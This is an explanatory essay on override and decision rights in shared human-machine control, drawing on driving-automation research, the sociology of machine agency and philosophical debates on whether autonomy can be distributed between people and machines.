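# Human override and decision rights when people and machines share control

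## What sharing control and overriding a machine mean

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time, and both affect the result. Examples include cars that help the driver steer and some systems used by surgeons and wheelchair users. An override occurs when either the person or the machine replaces the other's command with its own while the other is still acting. When people and software share control, someone has to decide whose command takes effect if the two conflict. The vocabulary for describing these arrangements is still loose, and Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, found little consensus even on what counts as shared control.

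Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver sits with both hands free. A lorry ahead hides part of the lane. The car brakes for something its radar has detected but the driver cannot see. There may be a stopped vehicle beyond the lorry, or the radar may have misread a sign gantry. The driver has noticed a van close behind and presses the accelerator.

Research on cooperative driving distinguishes authority, ability, control and responsibility, which can lie with different parties. For a car's speed at a given moment, authority means being allowed to decide it, ability means being able to decide it, control means actually deciding it, and responsibility means answering for the result.

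### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

Authority is what a person or machine is permitted to do in controlling the system, which may differ from what it is able to do. Designers mostly set it before anyone drives the car. It has two layers, permission to operate something, such as the brakes, and permission to change who operates it. The software in the motorway car may be allowed to brake hard but not to shut the driver out of the controls.

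A decision right is narrower than authority. It is the recognised entitlement to make a particular choice, or to stop or reverse another's choice, in a given situation. A driver can have authority over the accelerator in ordinary driving and still lack the right to cancel an emergency stop. Whether the driver has that right depends on the car's design and on the law.

Ability is what a person or machine can do in the time and with the information available. It requires perceiving the situation, choosing a suitable action and carrying it out. The driver can work the pedals but doesn't know what is in the lane beyond the lorry. The software has the radar signal and can brake faster than any person, but it may not be able to predict reliably what the van behind will do. Neither party's ability covers the whole situation on this stretch of motorway. Ability also changes from second to second,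 while authority usually stays where the designers put it. Designers try not to grant either party more authority than its ability can support.

A party controls events when it steers them towards the outcome it prefers. It does this by repeatedly perceiving the situation, choosing, acting and perceiving the result. Authority and ability make control possible, but someone still has to act. While the software brakes the car, it controls the car's speed. Once the driver presses the pedal, who controls the speed depends on how the engineers set up the pedal. The driver's command may replace the software's braking, blend with it or have no effect until the braking ends.

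Mistakes about who has control can result in too little control or too much. If the driver relies on the software while the software is set to rely on the driver, nobody steers, which engineers call a control deficit. A control surplus occurs when both act at once, for example when one brakes and the other accelerates. A deficit is usually more dangerous because a car without enough control may crash. Designers can often correct a surplus by giving the driver more control, but this remedy is doubtful on the motorway because the driver may be wrong about the road ahead.

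In *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standards body SAE International strongly discourages casual use of the word "control" because it has different meanings in law, engineering and ordinary speech. Saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority. The motorway driver is not operating the brakes but may well keep the authority to do so.

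Responsibility means a duty to act properly before a journey and liability to blame after a crash. Under a common division, the manufacturer is responsible for making the car behave as the technical standards of its day require, and the driver for using it as the manual prescribes. A driver may feel more or less responsible than a court later finds. An override alone does not settle who is to blame. If the car accelerates into a stopped vehicle, the manufacturer can point to the driver's use of the pedal, and the driver can point to the lorry that blocked the view.

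### Shared and traded control

In traded control, only one party is in control at a time. Two airline pilots trade control when one announces that they are taking over and the other confirms it. In shared control, both parties act at once. *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant that supplies about 80 per cent of the force needed to hold the car in its lane. The driver has to supply the other 20 per cent and so stays involved. To leave the lane, the driver can override the assistant without a handover by pushing the wheel past a set force.

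The motorway car was under traded control until the driver pressed the accelerator, because the software had the whole driving task. The car's design determines what happens next. If pressing the accelerator returns the driving task to the driver, control has traded back, but if the car combines the driver's command with the software's, control is shared for as long as the driver keeps pressing.

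A small simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues suggests that the distinction has practical consequences. Ten people drove a winding road with a force-feedback sidestick, under four degrees of automation from manual to full. At the end of each person's last run, the automation failed in a curve and a warning tone sounded. Five people were using a mode that did most of the driving but still needed some force from them in curves. All five recovered, though some strayed briefly into the opposite lane. The other five were using the fully automated mode, which allowed them to take their hands off the stick, and all five left the road.

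Full automation had its own benefit, since people completed an average of 35.2 items of a visual search task while the machine drove, compared with 6.6 when they drove manually. The study had only five people in each group and no statistical analysis, so the results are only suggestive, and Flemisch and colleagues themselves urged caution. The results do fit the idea that sharing a task preserves some of a person's ability to take it back.

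### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers often describe a person's involvement by reference to the control loop. The phrase "out of the loop" appears in a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control, and later writers used it for several different things. Some meant that a driver had let go of the wheel, others that a driver had stopped paying attention. A working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan tried to fix the meaning for cars. The resulting definitions, by Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, combine physical control with monitoring:

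- A driver in the loop physically controls the car and monitors the driving situation.
- A driver on the loop monitors the situation without physically controlling the car.
- A driver out of the loop is not monitoring the situation, whether or not that driver has physical control.

On the motorway, a driver who has been watching the traffic is on the loop when the braking starts, and enters the loop by pressing the accelerator. A driver who looks up from a phone and stamps on the pedal remains out of the loop, because that driver has gained some physical control but is not yet monitoring anything.

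Monitoring, as Merat and colleagues define it, requires the driver to look and also to understand how the situation will develop, including what the automated system is doing. Even the attentive motorway driver only partly meets this requirement, because the reason for the braking is out of sight. The definitions allow for this because they treat engagement as a continuum. They also show why putting a person in the loop does not guarantee a good decision, because even a fully engaged driver can lack an important fact.

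### What the driver has to do at each level of automation

The type of system determines how closely the motorway driver should have been watching. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, most of those involved with automated vehicles use SAE International's scale to describe what these systems can do. The scale runs from level 0 (no driving automation) to level 5 (full automation everywhere). Three of its levels matter for override.

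| Level | The driver's task while the system is on | When the driver asks to take over |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial automation) | Monitor the road and the system, and step in without waiting for an alert | The system disengages at once |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Respond when the system asks, or when the vehicle has an evident fault | The system disengages at once |
| 4 (high automation) | None; no driver need respond | The system may delay disengaging |

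At level 2, the driver's job includes correcting the machine, so pressing the accelerator is an ordinary part of supervising it, whether or not it is wise. At level 3, the driver may have been reading and doesn't have to monitor the car, but must be receptive to an alert. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having watched it. At level 4, there may be good reason for the car not to hand over control at once. A system steering through a tight bend can release control gradually, as the driver's steering shows that he or she is ready. A system driving in a close convoy can leave the convoy first.

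The levels describe roles that the manufacturer intends, and no test can measure them conclusively. Under SAE International's definitions, a level 3 driver who falls asleep is still the person expected to respond. The level therefore describes the driver's assigned task but not whether the driver is able to perform it. The scale also excludes automatic emergency braking because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role. If the motorway driver had been driving by hand and an emergency brake had cut in, the conflict at the pedals would look the same, but the car would count as level 0.

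Level 4 systems are the ones people most readily call autonomous. In this sense, the word refers to technical autonomy, which is a system's capacity to reach given goals under uncertainty without a person's intervention. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their own conduct by their own reasons and values. A car can have a great deal of technical autonomy without any personal autonomy.

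### Overriding, taking over and switching off

A takeover is a transfer of control from machine to person, initiated by either. The machine initiates it with a takeover request, a signal for the person to resume control. SAE International calls this a "request to intervene" and reserves the term for level 3, where the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. A level 4 car may also prompt somebody to drive, but safety does not depend on whether they do.

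The time budget is the time between a takeover request and the moment the person must be in control to avoid harm. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels 200 metres in a six-second budget. In that time the driver has to look up, make sense of the traffic, and get hands and feet into position.

If nobody takes over, an automated vehicle may carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre to reach a safe stop, such as pulling on to the hard shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. A level 4 system must be able to do this whenever it reaches the limits of its operating conditions or has a fault that does not disable it. A level 3 system may be able to do it only when the shoulder is free. When they cannot reach a free shoulder, some level 3 cars brake to a halt in their own lane, which SAE International classes separately as failure mitigation.

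On the motorway, the driver overrode the car by pressing the accelerator unprompted, against a command that the software was still carrying out. The car had issued no takeover request, and there was no time budget for a response. Responding to a takeover request involves no such conflict, because the machine has requested the change and the driver accepts the whole task.

Switching the system off differs from both sharing control and overriding. It ends the machine's part in the driving, and the driver need not disagree with the machine to do it. For example, a driver may switch the system off on an empty road to enjoy driving. An override can apply to only one command, such as speed, and leave the steering to the software. A driver who switches the system off just to stop the braking must immediately take over the steering as well.

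A single movement can perform two of these acts. In many cars, touching the brake both replaces the machine's command and shuts the system down. Some vehicles offer no full override. A driverless shuttle without pedals may have an emergency lever that lets passengers demand a stop but not choose a different path.

Britten and Hankey (2023), in *Human Factors of Driving Automation*, staged something close to the motorway case on a test track in Virginia. Their 36 participants rode in what seemed to be a level 3 car, but an experimenter in the back seat was driving it with a second set of controls. After about two hours on public roads, the participants followed another vehicle on the track at about 45 miles an hour. Their car either braked or swerved about 60 metres before a cardboard box in the lane, and the vehicle in front did the other.

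Of the 34 participants with usable video, eleven reached for the steering wheel and only two intervened, one during a braking manoeuvre and one during a swerve. Both safely used the brake pedal, which also cancelled the automation. Both had been looking at the road ahead just before the manoeuvre began. None of the twelve participants who had been looking elsewhere intervened.

The researchers read this as trust in the system and found it reassuring, because interrupting an evasive manoeuvre that the car is performing correctly may reduce safety. They cite earlier experiments in which drivers had to intervene and their overreaction created a potential danger. But participants in this study had reasons to stay calm that a motorway driver lacks. The manoeuvres were moderate, at about 0.3 g, well short of the car's limits. Participants also knew that somebody behind them could take the controls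 if safety required it. And the box came into view, so anyone who looked up could see why the car had braked.

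## Machines as actors in sociotechnical theory

Overriding a machine means replacing its command with another, so the word "override" implies that machines issue commands. Engineers rarely worry about this, but sociologists did, because most of them reserved the word "action" for what people do on purpose and saw machines as equipment people use. From the middle of the twentieth century, some sociologists abandoned parts of this distinction, and they still disagree about how much of it to abandon.

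Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London, who had studied British coal mining, took a modest first step towards treating machines as actors. They described workplaces as systems in which people, machines and the working environment affect one another, though they did not call machines actors. Earlier researchers had treated the material side of an organisation as a separate input from outside, according to *Agency in Sociotechnical Systems* (2022).

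### People and things on the same footing

Actor-network theory took that further step in the 1980s. Its best-known proponent, the French sociologist Bruno Latour, defined an actor as anything that changes a state of affairs. Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, retells Latour's favourite example, the automatic door-closer. Porters once shut the doors of public buildings behind visitors. The mechanical closer did the job more cheaply, but visitors now had to time their passage to suit it. Latour advised working out what a device contributes by imagining what people would have to do without it.

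Latour's colleague Michel Callon treated whole projects in this way. *The position fields of technology* (Schulz-Schaeffer, 2016) recounts his study of a French electricity company that tried and failed to establish an electric car in the early 1970s. The company's plan needed consumers, ministries, catalysts and electrons all to play their parts. A contaminated catalyst could ruin the project as thoroughly as drivers who refused to buy the car. Callon therefore saw no reason to explain the human and material failures differently.

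Treating people and things equally is a rule for how the researcher studies them, and it does not entitle a door-closer to anything. The rule helps explain why people sometimes find that they cannot intervene, since a device can limit what they do as firmly as a colleague can. But under Latour's definition, the driver's foot, the brake pedal and the software that overrides the pedal are all actors in the same sense. Finer distinctions are needed to determine which of them can stop the others.

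Actor-network theory also has no rule for where a network ends. The door-closer works only if visitors come, and visitors come only if there are roads and maps. Madeleine Akrich, another member of the school, conceded that researchers stop tracing these links when they get tired. Schulz-Schaeffer proposes a remedy from the sociology of roles, in which a technology is a set of related positions that people or artefacts can occupy, and the relations between the positions mark its boundary. The idea suits vehicles well because their designers mostly attach decision rights to positions, for example by giving control of the pedals to whoever sits in the driver's seat.

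### Five levels of technical agency

Werner Rammert, a sociologist of technology in Berlin, accepted Latour's refusal to divide the world into acting people and passive things, but he thought Latour had wrongly treated agency as a single category. In *Where the action is*, Rammert (2008) distinguishes degrees of agency instead. He bases this partly on how machines have changed. They used to stand still, follow a fixed mechanism and work alone, but many now move about, sense their surroundings, run programs and exchange signals with other machines.

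Rammert sorts technical objects into five levels by how they perform, regardless of their purpose, so a brake can belong to any of the five.

| Level | How the object behaves | Other examples | The brake at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Moves only when something outside moves it | Hammer, punch card | A simple mechanical brake |
| Semi-active | Does one thing by itself | Machine tool, record player | A small motor applies the brake |
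| Reactive | Adjusts through a feedback loop | Adaptive heating | A measuring instrument feeds readings back to the brake |
| Proactive | Starts its own programs | Car stabilisation | The brake on a high-speed train monitors conditions, computes and starts braking by itself |
| Cooperative | Coordinates itself across several units | Mobile robots, smart home | The brakes at different wheels exchange signals and adjust to one another |

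The level depends on the equipment and on how its parts connect, so engineers can move a brake up the scale by adding a sensor or a data link. Rammert thinks the ordinary language of mechanics is enough for the first two levels, and perhaps the third. Talk of agency becomes useful only once the parts of a system can behave in more than one fixed way and can search for information to choose among those ways.

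Rammert meant the scale as a description and did not apply it to emergencies, but a machine's level on it clearly affects how a person can intervene. A passive brake works only while a person applies force, so letting go stops it. A semi-active brake stops braking when someone cuts the power. Intervening in a reactive system is harder, because a feedback loop counteracts disturbances. If someone opens a window to cool a room with adaptive heating, the heating just works harder, so they have to change the target temperature instead.

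A proactive brake can start without anyone's command, so the person needs a way to interrupt an action already under way. This is the first level at which override becomes a routine design problem. With cooperative brakes, releasing one wheel may cause the others to brake harder, so the person needs a command that reaches them all. As the level rises, withholding effort gives a person less control, and more depends on whether the designers provided a means of intervening and whether it still works when the rest of the system adjusts.

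### Causality, contingency and intentionality

The five-level scale covers only technical objects. Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer also developed a three-level scheme for both people and machines, which they call the gradual concept of agency. They adapted it from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who had distinguished causing a change, having options, and being able to explain what one did. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer treat these as levels, and an action need not reach all three.

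The lowest level is causality, which only requires a person or machine to produce an effect, whether a brief disturbance or a lasting change. A cash machine and a bank clerk are equivalent at this level because both hand over money.

Contingency, the second level, requires that the machine can act differently, selecting among options as the situation changes. At the low end it picks from options that its designers listed in advance, and at the high end it generates courses of action that nobody listed. A plain door-closer doesn't meet this requirement, but a navigation device does, because it computes the possible routes and selects one.

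Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's 2002 essay *Technik und Handeln* (Technology and Action) describes an intelligent car brake. When the driver presses the pedal, the pressure does not go straight to the wheels. Within hundredths of a second, an on-board computer compares the car's speed, weight and the friction at each of the four wheels. It then turns the driver's command into a new one that avoids a skid.

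The engineers wanted the brake to prevent skids, and presumably the driver does too, but the brake itself has no intentions. It still counts as an actor at the second level because the test concerns observable behaviour, not inner states. The same pressure on the pedal produces one result on a dry road and another on ice, and the driver can't predict the result from the pedal alone. Drivers therefore have to deal with a second source of activity, where earlier drivers had a tool with one fixed effect. Rammert calls this relation interactivity, to distinguish it from interaction between people.

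Philosophers also debate whether agency requires intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard view that explains action through intention, but adds that beings incapable of intentional action seem capable of genuine agency. In comparing people with machines, Rammert also argues that people often act below the highest level open to them, as when they count out banknotes by habit. He estimates that only five per cent of human activity follows a reflected intention, but he gives no method for counting it, and the figure is best read as a provocation.

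The step from causality to contingency matters for intervention because at the first level the machine executes a person's command, while at the second the command is only one of several inputs. A driver who stamps on an intelligent brake to overrule another system in the car is still giving the brake computer a command to filter. Unless the engineers give the driver's command priority or a separate path, the computer may give an attempted override a lot of weight without carrying it out.

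Intentionality is the third and most disputed level. Rammert accepts that a chess program cannot literally intend to win. But people predict its moves by treating it as if it did, and programmers write beliefs, desires and intentions into the instructions of software agents. Rammert follows the pragmatist tradition, which looks for a concept's meaning in practice. On this account, a machine reaches the third level to the extent that people use the language of intention to control it or interpret what it does. At the low end, people ascribe simple dispositions to the machine, and at the high end, complex meanings guide its behaviour.

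### Should agency be kept for people?

Critics reply that anyone who says machines act "as if" they were agents has conceded that they aren't. The German philosopher of technology Günter Ropohl called the question of machine agency absurd, because machines can't set their own goals and so can only contribute to human action. Harry Collins and Martin Kusch, who studied artificial intelligence as sociologists of knowledge, took the question seriously but also concluded that only people act, while machines "behave".

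They explain why machines seem to act by pointing out that people try to perform some actions in exactly the same way every time, such as fitting a wheel on an assembly line. Because the movements follow a fixed procedure, a machine can reproduce them, and an observer who sees the same movements assumes that the machine is performing the same action. Unlike the machine, however, the assembly worker could have done the job differently and deliberately chose not to.

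In *Deutung und Delegation* (Interpretation and Delegation), Schulz-Schaeffer (2008) responds by separating two things that Collins and Kusch treat as one. The first is people's habit of interpreting events as actions. Nearly two thirds of the respondents to one online survey, most of them experienced computer users, admitted they had insulted or shouted at their computers. A man in Colorado shot his laptop four times and hung it on the wall of his bar. These interpretations affect what people do, whatever the computer is really like, but they are mostly spontaneous, and people withdraw them on reflection.

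Delegation is a stronger reason to treat machines as actors. Designers build or program a machine to do its task in one way and not in others. A gust of wind and a door-closer can shut the same door, but somebody designed the closer for that purpose, so its behaviour makes sense to its designer and user in a way that the wind's does not.

Collins and Kusch could accept all of this reply and still point out that the purpose belongs to the designer. To that extent, the disagreement is about a word. The intelligent brake is still somewhat difficult for their account, because its response varies with conditions that the driver has not perceived, rather than repeating one fixed movement. A driver who wants to overrule the brake has the same problem whether its response is called acting or behaving.

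Fritz, Brandt, Gimpel and Bayer (2020), in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, raise a moral version of the objection that is harder to set aside. They argue that "agent" and "agency" should apply only to people. They accept that computers have morally important effects, but think we need a separate vocabulary for those effects to do justice to human responsibility. For example, a manufacturer could shift blame to its software by describing it as an agent.

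The opposite habit, crediting actions only to people, also hides what machines contribute. A 2017 working paper by Schulz-Schaeffer, again called *Technik und Handeln*, examines the case least favourable to machine agency, in which a person simply uses a tool for a purpose. Even there, people understate the tool's contribution because they credit the whole action to whoever set the goal. After a crash, they can therefore attribute to the driver what the software did. The two concerns are compatible, since investigators can use the gradual scheme to describe who or what produced each part of an event while courts still hold only people and companies responsible for it. Shared control may also open gaps in responsibility, which a change of vocabulary will not close.

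### The levels applied to current AI

Schrape, a sociologist at the University of Stuttgart, extended the three levels to five to place artificial intelligence on them. He divides contingency into the ability to select among given courses of action and the ability to generate new ones. Above intentional action he adds cognitive transfer, the ability to carry knowledge and experience from one context into another. His example is John Boyd Dunlop, who had worked with rubber as a veterinarian before he developed the air-filled bicycle tyre.

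On this scale, an ideal bureaucrat who only follows set procedures is at the second level, below a navigation system, which is at the third. Schrape also places generative AI at the third level. He accepts that chatbots may show intentional action to some extent in particular kinds of exchange, but finds them limited in cognitive transfer. These placements date from March 2025, and AI systems have advanced so much since then that the higher placements need to be reassessed. Schrape holds that people and technology could in principle reach all five levels.

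Whether a machine selects or generates its actions affects how designers can provide for override. When it selects from a fixed list, they can examine each option in advance and decide where a person may interrupt. They cannot list the situations in which someone will want to interrupt a machine that generates new courses of action, so they have to provide a more general way of stopping it. The person who stops it may be looking at behaviour that nobody has seen before.

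Schrape focuses more on how machines change what people can do than on whether machines might one day act alone. Technology opens possibilities, but it also regulates conduct through its default settings and offers new means of social control. Once people have organised their work around a system, they find it hard to stop using it without putting themselves at a disadvantage. They gradually lose the power to intervene, even though the off switch may still work.

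### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

The levels describe how much agency a person or machine shows, but not where to look for it. Rammert approaches this question with a thought experiment that asks who or what is flying an Airbus taking some 200 tourists to Tenerife.

Rammert finds four candidates for who flies a plane on the human side alone: the captain, the team on board, the scattered group that includes the controllers, and the company. Most people would name the captain, who knows the destination, can consider alternatives and answers for the flight. But the captain works with a co-pilot and with controllers on the ground, and in some accidents their communication determined whether aircraft collided. The airline chose the route and the departure time, and without its paying passengers there would be no flight. Compared with the airline, the crew seem to be carrying out someone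 else's plan.

Engineers would start from the other side, with engines and rudders. These act only at the level of causality, and mentioning them explains little. Programs make more of a difference. For most of the flight, the autopilot measures and corrects the aircraft's height, speed and direction. An automatic landing system sometimes restricts the pilot's interventions, as do Airbus's well-known flight protections.

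Rammert concludes that the whole constellation of people, machines and programs does the flying, which he calls distributed agency. Many contributors jointly produce an action, and people single out one of them afterwards, usually for convenience. He limits the claim to advanced technology in established arrangements of this kind, and does not extend it to someone using a hammer.

The example shows how much the power to intervene depends on timing. The airline can cancel the flight the day before, and a controller can redirect it by radio an hour before landing. In the last seconds, only the pilots and the software can change the descent, and the software may restrict the pilots. A person can therefore have great influence over a flight without being able to override anything during it.

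Rammert's constellation describes who contributes to an action, but not whose command should prevail. The contributors include the tourist office and its reservation software, and nobody would expect either to abort a landing. The description needs to be combined with an account of decision rights, which Rammert does not supply.

Lucy Suchman, a pioneer in the study of how people use machines, holds that no machine acts outside relations with humans. Her piece with Caja Thimm in the special issue *From Automation to Autonomy* (2024) takes its title from this claim. The claim counts against any attempt to assign a level of agency to a machine considered by itself. A "proactive" train brake starts by itself only in a narrow sense, since engineers chose the conditions under which it starts and maintenance staff keep its sensors working. Schrape quotes Suchman's earlier warning against discourses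 that "mystify" the agency of AI.

Close observation of people with machines supports the relational view. *When a Robot Comes to Life* (Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik, 2022) analyses video of families with a toy robot called Cozmo and treats the robot's agency as transient, arising during the interaction and rapidly changing form. One episode with a toy can't establish much about aircraft, but it shows why a fixed label for a machine may mislead.

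Rammert's account is compatible with most of this, since he too makes relations the unit of study and says that an act gets its meaning from the responses that follow. A wink, for example, is a flirtation only if the people involved treat it as one in their next two moves. Suchman's point weakens the five-level scale, which classifies devices, more than it weakens the Tenerife example. It is also useful to anyone who has to intervene, because people in a design office may have decided years earlier whether a pilot's command would prevail.

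### Hierarchy and framed interactivity

Constellations with the same members can work in very different ways, two of which Rammert contrasts. In the first, a hierarchy, designers divide the work among specialised parts, link the parts in a fixed sequence and program their responses in advance. The parts depend tightly on one another, and commands pass down the chain. Rammert thinks this works best where inputs and surroundings stay stable, as in mass production.

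Rammert uses the term "framed interactivity" for an arrangement whose parts work in parallel and depend on one another more loosely. They adapt to each other and to the situation within limits, which are the "frame". He models the idea on Edwin Hutchins's study of a navigation team that brought a warship into San Diego harbour after its navigation system had failed. One person looked for landmarks, another measured angles, and a third drew lines on the chart. They settled into a workable pattern by trial, without planning it or having a superior assign each step.

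A hierarchy gives the person at the top an obvious place to intervene. The parts below have no discretion, so they will obey a command to stop if it reaches them, but they will also obey a mistaken command. Under framed interactivity, no one can simply dictate the outcome, because the other parts adjust to whatever the person does. The person can still act as one participant among several, or change the frame.

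The lane-keeping assistant that Flemisch and colleagues describe works this way on a small scale, and the force a driver must apply to override it is part of the frame. Whoever sets that force too high takes away much of the driver's power to intervene, even though the driver never lets go of the wheel.

Rammert wrote in 2008 that designers had rarely built systems of this kind, and he expected more of them once people had balanced the frames and agreed to them. He argues from organisations and software research, and offers no trial showing that framed interactivity is safer than hierarchy. Agreement to the frame is also hard to achieve, since few drivers know the force threshold in their car and fewer have been asked about it.

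### What an override takes back

Schulz-Schaeffer's analysis of delegation helps to explain why taking a task back from a machine is not simply the reverse of handing it over. *Die Autonomie instrumentell genutzter Technik*, a chapter on the autonomy of technology that people use as a tool, separates three dimensions of an action. The effective dimension is producing the effect. The regulatory dimension covers how the action proceeds, including its planning, steering and checking. The intentional dimension is the goal that gives the action its point.

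Delegating a task to a machine always means handing over the action and at least part of the control over it. Someone who switches on a coffee machine leaves it to pour the water and to control the pouring. People who know how to make coffee can still check the machine's work, because they can tell at once if something goes wrong. A cashier cannot do this with a machine that counts a thousand banknotes a minute. The cashier can test the machine beforehand but has to trust it during the count.

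A navigation device goes further by also planning. It may send the driver along an unexpected road because it has traffic reports the driver lacks. Schulz-Schaeffer compares this to hiring a lawyer or seeing a doctor, where clients hand over the planning because the expert knows better how to reach their goals. With an ordinary navigation device, the driver still drives and can ignore the advice, so there is nothing to override. An automatic parking system both plans and carries out the manoeuvre, so a driver who disagrees has to override it.

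An override rarely takes back the effective dimension. When a driver presses the accelerator to override the car's braking, the engine still moves the car. The driver takes back only part of the regulatory dimension, the steering of one piece of the action. An override also does not supply the knowledge that justified the delegation. The driver who cancels the braking on the motorway controls the speed but learns nothing about what lies beyond the lorry. An override therefore works best where the person still does the checking, as with the coffee machine. With the banknote counter, a person can stop the count but has no better count to use instead.

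Schulz-Schaeffer's comparison with experts also points to a limitation that a person may be able to compensate for. Lawyers and doctors are competent in typical situations, and they help a particular client to the extent that the client's case fits a type. The same is true of a program. A person who can see that the present case does not fit has a reason to intervene, even without knowing more than the machine in general.

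A person who chooses the destination and leaves the route to a machine may still give up some control over the intentional dimension, because a choice of means often involves a choice between goals. A route planner may propose a faster train connection with a greater risk of missing the next train. A traveller who cared most about arriving on time has then unintentionally delegated part of that priority. Overriding the plan can restore it, but Schulz-Schaeffer's traveller discovers the mismatch only after setting off, when some of the alternatives are no longer available.

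## Whether autonomy can be distributed between people and machines

Rammert concluded that people, machines and programs together fly tourists to Tenerife. People and machines might share agency in this way without sharing autonomy, because autonomy means self-government, and a group can act together without governing itself. The prisoners in a chain gang, for example, build a road together although none of them chose to build one.

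Whether autonomy can be distributed between a person and a machine affects how to judge an override. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports the view that a person's autonomy prevents, or ought to prevent, paternalistic interference in their life. A powered wheelchair that steers away from a table against its user's command seems to interfere in this way. But if the user and the chair formed a single autonomous unit, the correction would look more like self-control, and the user would have less reason to complain.

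### Which notions of autonomy a machine can satisfy

The meaning of "autonomy" has changed considerably over time. *Four notions of autonomy* (Wagner and Heinrichs, 2024) warns of the pitfalls of using one name for several concepts. *Normgiving Technology?* (Gransche, 2024) traces the word from politics through moral philosophy to engineering.

In ancient Greece, autonomy was the right of a state to make its own laws, free from foreign rule and from tyranny at home. Machines do not have this political autonomy, and individuals cannot have it alone because making law requires recognition by others.

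Immanuel Kant applied the idea to persons. In his account of moral autonomy, a rational will obeys only principles it could accept as laws for everyone. Gransche finds no such will in present machines and leaves aside whether a future machine might have one.

Personal autonomy is less demanding. People whose values come from tradition, upbringing or fear of punishment can still be autonomous if they can accept or reject those values as their own. For Gransche, the sign of this ability is that a person can think a rule valid and still decide to make an exception to it, which he says no robot could do. He points out that a car with this kind of autonomy would be useless, because it could refuse a trip to Munich if it preferred to stay where it was.

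Refusing a request does not by itself show personal autonomy, since chatbots refuse some requests because their developers trained them to. A person's refusals also have causes, so the difference must lie in how the person relates to those causes. *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia, 2026) looks for this difference in a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The theory requires that the process producing the action respond to reasons, and that the agent have made that process their own by taking responsibility for it.

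Battaglia argues that machines fail both conditions. The claim about the first is open to dispute, since a car that brakes for a child but not for a plastic bag responds to a difference that matters. Current AI systems can also give reasons and revise an answer when challenged. The second condition is a more serious obstacle. When an automated car injures someone, the victim seeks an explanation and compensation from the people and companies behind it, because the car cannot answer for what it did.

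Many machines have technical autonomy, since they can choose a route, adapt it to traffic and learn from earlier failures. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the ability to choose means to given goals "weak autonomy", and the ability to set and revise one's own goals "strong autonomy". According to *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), people must set the goals and rules of all so-called autonomous systems from outside, so "automated driving" would be a better name than "autonomous driving".

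Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) observe that the word "autonomy" is descriptive when engineers apply it to robots but normative in human life. An engineer who calls a vacuum cleaner autonomous is describing how it works, but a doctor who says the same of a patient usually also means that others should respect the patient's decision.

### The argument for distributed autonomy

The case for distributing autonomy over people and machines can be set out in four steps:

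1. Autonomy comes in degrees, so a machine can have some of it without having as much as a person.
2. Autonomy depends on relations, so it need not lie within one individual.
3. Some groups of people and machines set and revise their own course.
4. Autonomy can therefore belong to such a group.

Thimm and colleagues support the first two steps in their introduction to *From Automation to Autonomy*, where they call autonomy "gradual, relational, and attributional" and treat it as both individual and collective. Thomas Christian Bächle goes furthest in *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. He holds that autonomy is a quality human-machine systems enact, not a property of either the person or the machine.

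Even if autonomy is "attributional", or partly a matter of what people ascribe, treating a group as autonomous isn't enough to make it so. People also ascribe malice to their computers when they are angry, then withdraw the charge when they calm down. Ascribing personal autonomy also has practical consequences, such as who may refuse medical treatment, so people need grounds for doing it.

### Two scales of autonomy

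Both technical and personal autonomy come in degrees. A lane-keeping assistant has less technical autonomy than a car that drives itself across a city. A blog post by 4TU, a federation of Dutch universities of technology, draws on the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie, who divides personal autonomy into three dimensions. One is self-governance, the ability to make choices that fit one's own commitments and values. A technology can support a person's autonomy in one respect while reducing it in another.

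The argument also has to place people and machines on the same scale. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* describes one continuous spectrum from pursuing external goals to generating and revising goals. But a machine can get much better at pursuing external goals without getting closer to generating or revising goals. A route planner that takes account of weather, tolls and roadworks chooses better routes than its predecessor, but it is no closer to evaluating whether the journey is worth making.

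Defenders of a single scale can reply that no sharp line divides means from goals. Someone who tells a machine to "arrange my holiday" leaves it to set many smaller goals, such as reaching a particular airport by noon. This is a fair point about the middle of the scale, where the machine decides more as the instruction gets broader. But the person can still decide that the holiday was a bad idea, and the machine's smaller goals then lose their purpose.

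Gransche calls the use of one word for human and technical autonomy "a mere equivocation". If he is right, the argument for distributed autonomy fails whenever it starts from a machine's technical autonomy and concludes that a group has personal autonomy. The argument remains sound if "autonomy" means technical autonomy throughout, but then it shows only that a person and a machine can together reach a goal under uncertainty that neither could reach alone, not who governs.

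### Depending on others and governing with them

The second premise draws on relational autonomy, a family of theories that feminist philosophers did much to develop. Relational theorists argue that people learn to reflect and choose through their relationships, and that an oppressive setting can damage this ability even in someone who reasons well. They reject the picture of an autonomous person as someone who forms preferences alone and then enters into relationships.

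Some of these theorists see good relationships as a cause of autonomy. Others, whom Battaglia follows, think that being heard, taken seriously and given fair options is part of what autonomy is. Even on this stronger view, the people who support someone's autonomy do not share it, just as a creditor does not share the debtor's debt, although there can be no debt without a creditor.

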